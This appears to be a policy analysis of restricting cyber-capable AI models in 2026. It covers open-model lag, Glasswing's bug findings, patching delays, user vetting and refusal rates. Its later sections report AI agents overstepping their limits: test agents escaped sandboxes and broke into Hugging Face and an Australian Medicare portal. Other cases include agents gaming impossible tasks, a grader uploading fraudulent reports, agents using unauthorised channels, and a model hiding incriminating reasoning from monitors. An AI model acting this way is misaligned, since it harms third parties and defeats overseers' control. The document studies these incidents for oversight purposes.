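Restricting a model that can attack software can only delay attackers, because developers can hardly remove that ability and governments would struggle to enforce a ban. The delay is useful if defenders fix the flaws the model reveals before other people reach the same capability. Events since 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, allow a rough estimate of how long each takes.

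### How soon rivals caught up

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted about three weeks. On 30 April AISI published tests in which GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already on general sale, as the blogger Willison (2026) noted that day.

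OpenAI may not have needed to focus on hacking for GPT-5.5 to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI shares Anthropic's view that hacking skill increasingly comes from general progress in AI, which other companies are also making.

The next gap was shorter. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June. OpenAI's model scored 85.6% on CyberGym and Anthropic's 83.8%, according to Lushbinary's *GPT-5.5-Cyber vs Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This is weak evidence that OpenAI had moved ahead, because the difference is small and CyberGym tests how well models find vulnerabilities, which is only one part of an attack.

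*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes sceptics who concluded that Mythos had never been special because GPT-5.5 had equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. But equal results could also mean that two companies made the same large advance at nearly the same time. AISI counts both models' results among the largest jumps it has seen since it began testing, which supports this second explanation.

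Defenders lose most of their lead when somebody offers an equally capable model without effective safeguards. A rival can match the capability without giving it to attackers. OpenAI, for example, put safeguards on GPT-5.5 and vetted the users of GPT-5.5-Cyber. On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without effective safeguards. The earliest date in that range was the start of December.

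### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the most likely source of an unprotected equivalent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the institute's first estimate of how far they trail closed models. The researchers found the closed model that each open model matched and counted the months between the two releases. They tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks such as The Last Ones.

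| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model | More than 7 months |

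AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the lag may be slightly shorter than the table shows.

The open models were cheap, and refusals did little to hinder the testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. One long attempt at a network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but repetition does not help with a step the model cannot do at all.

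When progress is fast, a model only months behind can be much less capable. AISI had estimated that the length of tasks leading models could finish was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind could finish tasks between about a third and a little over half as long as those the leading models could finish. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, which would widen the difference. Help Net Security reports that AISI did not know whether the two models' results were an isolated break from the trend or the start of faster progress.

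AISI measured open models' lag against models from before April, and warned that its result does not predict when open models will repeat the April jump. If the lag had held, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between early August and early November.

Kimi K3, released by Moonshot AI at the end of July, was the first serious candidate. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the best open-weight model yet on offensive tasks but could not reach the hardest levels of ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing. It did not refuse to help with attacks. The results suggest that open models lag further on difficult exploits than on AISI's short tasks. They do not show exactly how far Kimi K3 was from April's Mythos Preview, because the comparison was with the leading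 American models.

### Copying and theft

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, could shorten the lag. But The Decoder suggests that it may help explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. One plausible reason is that public models answer ordinary programming questions freely but refuse many requests for exploits, so a developer training on their answers would collect few exploits. If this is right, safeguards preserve the lag as well as blocking requests from individual attackers, though a developer with an approved account could get around them.

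If someone stole the weights, defenders would immediately lose their lead over the thief. The states at the top of RAND's scale are the most capable of such a theft, and a state would have good reason to keep its copy secret. Criminal gangs might then still have to wait for an open model. A theft could therefore expose a foreign ministry to espionage immediately but change little for a small hospital, unless the thief published or sold the weights.

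### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Glasswing's original partners found at least 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Anthropic reported on 22 May that most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

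Anthropic's May update gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Companies do seem able to fix their own code quickly, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Customers of Claude Security, which used a weaker model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

Open-source software has better public figures. Anthropic has used Claude models to scan it separately from the partners' work, and pays six outside firms to check what the models find. Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November on its public dashboard:

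| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for all findings. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical, or about one in seven. Anthropic expected maintainers to fix many more once they had had the usual 90 days to respond, but more than five months later the overall proportion fixed was no higher.

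Human checking is the first bottleneck. Firms had looked at only 17% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic says it has not yet reported many of the flaws it knows are real. Anthropic therefore holds a large and growing list of unfixed flaws in other people's software.

The next bottleneck is the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but that average can include only flaws already fixed, so it understates how long fixes take.

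The security company VulnCheck is much harsher about these results. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws. Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that the counts differ because Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 entries as "fixed", while its total of 629 also includes flaws that maintainers repaired without replying to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, and VulnCheck has an interest in the argument because it sells vulnerability data. Even so, 629 is small compared with 5,087.

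Garrity's point about duplicates may matter more. He thinks the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover and fix the flaw first. The ledger listed 2 duplicate findings on 8 September and 1,670 on 2 November, though some of the increase may come from Anthropic updating the ledger in batches. If outsiders are finding the same flaws in such numbers, attackers can probably find some of them too, and the defenders' lead is shorter than a comparison of models suggests.

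Maintainers have to spend time assessing reports that turn out to be minor or not vulnerabilities at all. Anthropic sent 45 reports to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had published 34 of them by early November. Of those 34, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and still had nine to assess. Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

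On 26 October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. It now takes these reports only in public. This saves the volunteers work, but it also lets attackers see these flaws before anyone has fixed them.

### From a patch to a patched hospital

A patch protects a system only once someone installs it. The credit rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data ended in February 2026, before Mythos. Since then, three Microsoft monthly releases in a row have each set a company record for the number of fixes, so its customers have had more to install.

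Attackers move much faster. Pogorelec (2026) reports, using data from the security company Rapid7, that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure. Townsend (2026) reports that attackers took three days on average to exploit severe flaws.

These figures complicate the case for a restricted model. While only Mythos can find a flaw, restricting access to Mythos protects everyone whose software contains it. Once the maintainer publishes a patch, an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and a weaker model may be enough to write the exploit. Organisations that patch slowly are then in more danger than before. A programme that finds thousands of flaws therefore helps fast patchers but leaves slow ones with thousands of published flaws to fix before attackers exploit them.

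Evidence on hospitals is thinner. Cobalt, a company that tests networks by attacking them, reports in *Healthcare Industry Takes 8 Months to Resolve Half of Serious Vulnerabilities* that healthcare organisations resolved only 57.4% of the serious weaknesses its testers found, compared with 80.2% in transport. The median time for those they resolved was 58 days, but resolving half of all the serious weaknesses took about eight months. These were weaknesses in particular networks, and a software patch would not fix some of them, so the figures are only a rough guide to patching.

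Check Point's *Exposure Management Gap Report* claims that 30% of utilities close critical exposures in under an hour. The claim comes from a vendor's marketing and leaves out how long the other 70% take, which matters most here.

Flaws that firms don't fix in the first three months also tend to stay unfixed. At 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Firms don't necessarily take that long to fix nearly every flaw, because a count of open flaws leaves out those they fixed quickly.

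On 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Few organisations could soon patch that quickly, but taking a system off the open internet protects it even if a patch never comes.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how the two periods interact. Suppose every unpatched system has the same chance of getting its patch each month. The share of systems patched before attackers catch up is then:

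share patched = 1 − exp(−*L*/*T*)

*L* is the lead in months and *T* is the average time to patch. The first and last rows below use invented values of *T*. The middle row uses Moody's median of 87 days, which under this formula means an average of about 4.1 months.

| Average time to patch | 4-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 93% |
| 4.1 months | 62% | 86% |
| 12 months | 28% | 49% |

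Cobalt found that hospitals take eight months to resolve half of their weaknesses, which would put them close to the bottom row of the table. Given the lag AISI measured, a restriction would therefore give a typical organisation time to patch most of its systems, but a typical hospital time to patch fewer than half.

Only the ratio of *L* to *T* matters, so halving the time to patch helps as much as doubling the lead. With a 4-month lead, cutting the average time to patch from 12 months to 6 would raise the share from 28% to 49%, as would four more months of restriction. Governments have more influence over the time to patch than over the lead, because they can pay for a hospital's technicians and replacement equipment but cannot make a Chinese developer wait.

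The table overstates the benefit of restriction because the calculation starts when a patch is ready. If finding, checking and repairing a flaw takes 2 months of a 4-month lead, only 2 months remain for installation. The shares in the first column for average patch times of 3 and 12 months then fall to 49% and 15%. The lead does not help defenders with flaws that stay in Anthropic's queue for its whole length.

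The calculation also treats each flaw separately, while an attacker may need only one. If a network has ten flaws and each has an independent 74% chance of being patched in time, the chance that all ten are patched in time is about 5%. An organisation that installs one update usually installs others at the same time, so the true figure would be higher than 5%, but still lower than 74%.

The formula assumes that every system is eventually patched, but some never are because their makers have stopped supporting them. It gives a hospital's patient records the same weight as a spare laptop. It also treats the end of the lead as a single day, although better-resourced attackers will catch up before others, and it ignores attackers who learn from the patches themselves. It also leaves out other defences that reduce the damage, such as strong login checks and a well-divided network, which can contain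 an intruder who gets through an unpatched flaw.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Until late September, defenders seemed to be using their time well. Martin reported on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Townsend reported that AI had appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked between July and September.

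Three official sources then provided contrary evidence. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted government, police and other critical organisations around the world since at least October.

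None of this evidence measures the effect of AI well. The Japanese figure is the most precise and implies a daily rate at least seven times as high as in the spring. Many of those breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers unauthorised access of every kind, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the attackers or the agencies they had targeted. The FBI also did not say how many incidents there were.

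The British and American warnings both concern agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that direct an AI model through the steps of an attack, much like the harnesses Schneier described. The main one is ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing networks that attackers were misusing within weeks of its release in July. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that ARTEX automates an attack from the first survey of a network to the theft of data, while people still pick the targets and supervise.

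ARTEX also shows that withdrawing a published tool does little to help. The software site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October. A search of internet data up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

Supporters of restriction can point out that the attackers mostly relied on open models, which nobody can switch off. The NCSC blamed cheap open models, along with resold access to closed ones. Martin reports that it also found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". On this reading, ordinary criminals did not yet have the restricted skill of finding unknown flaws and turning them into exploits, and releasing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have made the autumn's attacks much worse.

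Critics read the same sentence as evidence against restriction. They argue that if attackers can do this much damage with old flaws and free models, keeping Mythos from the public did not protect the victims. It may have hurt some of them, as when Hugging Face had to turn to a Chinese model during an attack. They add that the money spent on vetting might have done more good if spent on updates.

Restriction did not prevent these attacks, as critics point out, but it was never likely to, because the attackers did not need the capabilities that were withheld. The supporters' inference is also incomplete, because criminals may have used old flaws either for lack of a better model or because old flaws still worked and new ones were not worth the effort. The events of the autumn are therefore much better evidence about slow patching than about whether a few months of restricted access are worthwhile.

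VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if the programme had worked and defenders had repaired the flaws before attackers could use them.

### Data that could settle the question

Investigators could separate these explanations if they recorded a few more facts about each serious attack:

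- whether the attacker used an open model, a resold account or stolen weights;
- whether the flaw was already public, and how long a patch had been available;
- whether a restricted programme had found the flaw first, and on what date.

Anthropic's ledger already makes part of the last item possible. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a fingerprint of the details that doesn't reveal them, like the one Shavit proposed for model weights. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the company had recorded the flaw earlier. Investigators could then compare the date the hash was published with the date of the first known attack. OpenAI and the Glasswing partners could keep similar ledgers of their own findings and also record when half and nine-tenths of affected machines had the patch.

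AISI could keep testing new open models on the tasks that Mythos Preview solved in April to find out when the lead over the public ended. Anthropic admitted about 50 partners in April and 150 more in June, so researchers could also compare break-ins at these two groups and at similar organisations that never joined. The comparison would be imperfect because the groups differ in size and skill. But if an open model reached Mythos Preview's level and the early members then suffered far fewer attacks through newly discovered flaws than the others, that would be strong evidence that the months of restricted access had protected them. If all the groups suffered equally, the critics would have the better case.

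## Whether vetting and containment work

Restricting a model protects people only while its custodian keeps hostile users out and the model under control. Vetting means screening users, and containment means keeping the model within the computers and tasks assigned to it. The best-documented failures of 2026 were containment failures and involved no hostile user.

### The arithmetic of screening

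Suppose 20,000 people apply to use a restricted cyber model and 40 of them are hostile. These numbers are invented, but attackers would probably be a small minority of real applicants too. The custodian can choose between two checks:

| | Moderate check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers it catches | 90% | 99% |
| Share of honest applicants it wrongly refuses | 10% | 40% |
| Attackers admitted, on average | 4 | 0.4 |
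| Defenders turned away | 1,996 | 7,984 |
| Defenders admitted | 17,964 | 11,976 |

Because only 1 applicant in 500 is hostile, most of the people refused by even a good check are honest. Defenders make up 98% of those the moderate check turns away. The strict check keeps out 3.6 more attackers on average than the moderate check, but it also refuses 5,988 more defenders, or about 1,660 for each additional attacker it keeps out. Even with the strict check, there is about a one in three chance that at least one attacker gets in, if the check's mistakes are independent of each other.

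Whether that tradeoff is justified depends on how much harm one attacker could do with the model. It would be clearly wrong for a tool that helps people read suspicious code, but might be reasonable for one that can break into a hardened network on its own. This is a good argument for tiered access, with the strict check only for the top tier.

Monitoring after admission changes the result, because how people use a model is better evidence of their intentions than their application. Suppose monitoring finds half of the remaining attackers each month. Four months after the moderate check, an average of 0.25 attackers would be left, fewer than the strict check alone lets in. The programme would have turned away about 6,000 fewer defenders than under the strict check. Over a year, the four attackers would have about 8 months of access between them instead of 48. Monitoring would also wrongly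 suspend some honest members. If this happened to 1 in 1,000 each month, about 215 defenders would lose access over the year.

Monitoring can catch attackers only after they have started. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through AISI's hardest range took just over five hours, so a system that needs a month to notice an attacker would be nearly useless for a model like that. As models get stronger, monitoring has to work faster, and the custodian has to rely more on vetting users before giving them access.

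Screening applicants also does little about members who later sell their accounts or lose control of them. If this happened to 1 in 1,000 members approved under the moderate check each year, it would affect about 18 accounts, more than four times the number of attackers who got in by applying.

Error rates for vetting are hard to find. In the 2016 undercover tests of radioactive source licensing, one of three invented companies obtained a licence, but that sample is too small to give a reliable rate. A developer could measure how often its own vetting wrongly approves applicants by paying outsiders to submit false applications. It could estimate wrongful refusals by investigating a random sample of rejected applicants much more thoroughly than usual.

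### Defenders who are refused

There is better evidence on how often models refuse honest requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) studied 2,390 requests made by defenders in an authorised US competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals.

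The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. Students who said they had permission were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who didn't say so. Another test on the same tasks suggested that the claim of permission itself caused much of the difference.

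The three models in the study date from 2024, so these rates don't describe the products on sale in late 2026. The result about permission will probably hold for longer. A model can't check a typed claim of permission, and attackers make the same claim, so it is reasonable for the model to give it little weight. Vetting helps because the provider has confirmed something about the account instead of relying on what the user types.

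*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers judge requests by their technical substance and ignore stated intent. Developers would consider factors including how much a request would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. This should make refusals more consistent. But an attacker and a defender who ask for the same thing would get the same answer, so developers would still have to choose between helping some attackers and refusing some defenders.

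Complaints continued after the new access programmes opened. Axios reported in August 2026 that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Some of them had presumably already passed vetting, since OpenAI's lower tier at the time completed only 2% of the most advanced requests. Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that refusals slow defenders while attackers pick a model that doesn't refuse. Cisco sells security products, but it is also a partner in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, so it has better access than most of the defenders it speaks for.

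The clearest case is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked the company's requests during the July attack because they included logs with real attack commands. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 instead. It ran the model on its own hardware, so the stolen passwords in the logs stayed inside the company, and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events.

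Vetting would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had applied for access before the intrusion, which lasted about three days. Even a decision within two days, which Anthropic later aimed for in its lowest tier, would have come after most of the damage was done.

### What outside tests of safeguards show

SecureBio found that Astra's biology safeguards allowed 17.1% of dangerous requests and refused 4.7% of harmless ones. If each answer were independent, a person who needed five separate dangerous answers would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting all of them on the first attempt, and an honest researcher making five harmless requests would have about a 21% chance of at least one refusal.

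The first of these figures is too optimistic, because a person can try again, and someone who finds a weakness can often use it more than once. OpenAI's assumption that repeated refusals will stop a weapon-maker therefore depends on how quickly it suspends the accounts of people who keep trying.

The four firms that found no serious jailbreak in Astra's defences may have missed one. Anthropic had also tested Fable 5 before selling it, but the weakness that led to the June directive came to light within three days.

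### Use without approval, and resale

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that members of a private group on the chat service Discord had used Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it, without ever applying for access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group still had access about two weeks later and had reportedly used the model continuously, though not for attacks.

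Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The reports describe people using the model and don't suggest that anyone copied its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

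David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable, since thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies. Anthropic had carefully chosen about 50 organisations, but each brought its own staff and suppliers, whom Anthropic had not chosen. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, which goes well beyond the evidence. The fact that a curious group got in with an insider's help shows little about whether a foreign intelligence agency has done so.

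Resale causes a similar problem, since one approved customer can supply any number of unapproved ones. The NCSC's November warning is good evidence that attackers buy resold access to closed models. It is weaker evidence of trade in restricted models such as Mythos, because most of the accounts on offer are probably ordinary ones with ordinary safeguards. A developer may be able to spot resale from an account's activity, for example if the account is suddenly used around the clock on unrelated targets. Stronger identity checks at sign-up would help less, because the reseller may be who they claim to be.

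### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran them in sandboxes meant to be cut off from the internet. The models, working as agents, escaped the sandboxes and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

OpenAI models ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. They also obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale, also took part.

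No one had told the agents to attack anybody. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks that the models couldn't solve honestly. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. Some agents noted that the break-in was unethical and stopped, while others carried on.

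OpenAI missed several chances to prevent it. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the cyber tests, and those on duty advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, the company found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. It made repairs and resumed cyber tests two days later.

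Hugging Face detected the intruders before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an attack by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face whose agents they were, and it told the public the next day.

### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system three weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

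Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
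| 11 September | The agency's staff first read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, with the subject of a "security vulnerability". The Australian government was therefore responsible for nine of the 92 days, though a call to a senior official would have avoided most of that delay. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, and it took another 29 to tell anyone. A legal deadline for reporting incidents could shorten only the second period, so better monitoring is needed to shorten the first.

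On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the lessons of the Hugging Face attack. An agent from the same company had broken into an Australian government portal five weeks earlier, but the government did not learn of it until seven weeks after the notice.

*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and its own response, and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to report such incidents.

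### How common these incidents are

OpenAI had listed 19 incidents by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most took place in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, on 26 June, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency, which OpenAI discovered in September.

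TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. Some of them may not have been broken into.

Outsiders depend heavily on the company for such figures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents' attack on a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known about the attack for weeks. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for disclosing this kind of incident. Nine days after that report, OpenAI disclosed six more cases and announced a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

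OpenAI's long list may partly reflect a more thorough search. Anthropic has had similar failures. The Nightly's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing* describes tests in which Claude had internet access by mistake. Anthropic said that Claude did not deliberately try to escape in any of them.

Outside testers have also lost control of models. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise run by Irregular, the security company that later assessed Astra. Irregular had mistakenly connected the exercise to the internet, and the model attacked a real website that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The Australian news agency AAP reported that an agent used fake identities in a test by AISI. AISI did not name the model, but a researcher at CivAI, a Californian non-profit, thought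 it was Mythos. Anthropic said it was seeking more details.

AISI is a government body with long experience of testing dangerous models, so its trouble suggests that moving a model into government custody would not solve the problem. Any custodian has to run its model with safeguards off to find out what it can do.

### What controls on internal use would change

Vetting users could not have prevented any of these incidents. Neither the Hugging Face incident nor the Canberra one involved a malicious customer, and the main model in the Hugging Face incident had no customers. The strict check in the screening example would have turned away 7,984 defenders without affecting the July tests.

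Controls on the developer's own work would have had a better chance. The most direct is to isolate models behind several independent layers, so that one failure doesn't let a model reach the internet. After the incidents, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also does little good if nobody acts on it, as the decision of 27 June shows. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert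 is false.

OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during the same kind of test, and found that the safeguards in ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. A developer can't use these safeguards when measuring a model's full ability, but it can use them for most other internal work and reserve the strictest isolation for the exceptions.

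Training also matters, because a model rewarded for cheating will cheat more. In the hospital data case, the automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks rewards for undetected cheating may explain the Hugging Face attack too. OpenAI's investigation partly supports this, since it found that training had reinforced similar behaviour in the main model. The company now rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible.

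Containment controls slow down research. Their false alarms do less harm than those of vetting, though, because pausing a test by mistake only delays the developer, while wrongly refusing a hospital may leave it without help it needs.

Results so far are encouraging but incomplete. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This may overstate the improvement, because Astra is also less likely to reveal incriminating information in the reasoning that monitors read. On 6 October, after OpenAI had introduced many of the new controls, one of its automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

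Scale makes the remaining risk hard to eliminate. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. If there were two billion, its 19 incidents would average about one per 100 million runs, although a single incident can involve many runs. A safety test of 10,000 runs would almost certainly miss behaviour that rare.

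## What restrains those who hold the capability

A custodian that screened its users perfectly and never lost control of its model could itself still misuse the model or hoard the software flaws it found. Intelligence agencies and private firms have held powerful hacking tools for decades, and their record is the best available evidence of how well any restraint works on those who hold such capabilities.

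### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

An agency that finds a zero-day can tell the software's maker, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying or attack. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it developed in 2008 and 2009. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have at stake. The government published the process's charter in November 2017, and it sets out these steps:

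1. The agency reports the flaw to the NSA, which acts as secretariat, and recommends either disclosure or secrecy.
2. The NSA tells the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object.
3. Agencies that disagree have seven business days to reach a compromise.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board votes. It meets monthly and includes the intelligence agencies, the FBI and departments such as Commerce, State and Homeland Security. An agency that loses can contest the decision.
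5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency tells the maker, if possible within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw secret, the board reviews the choice every year.

The White House charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Officials weigh how many people rely on the product and how severe the flaw is against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work. They also consider the effect on companies and allies. They can choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as advising some organisations on how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

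In the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent*, Rob Joyce, then its cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some software flaws secret. He compared disclosing everything to unilateral disarmament. He also argued that American disclosures were unlikely to fix the flaws adversaries were using, because the government could not see what those adversaries had found.

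Joyce's second argument depends on rivals rarely finding the same flaws. That assumption had some support at the time. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days within a year. At that rate, the chance that somebody else finds a particular flaw within five years is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25%. If AI raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 30%, the chance would be 83%. The sharp rise in duplicate findings on Anthropic's ledger suggests that the rate is going up. If it is, a yearly review would come too late for many flaws.

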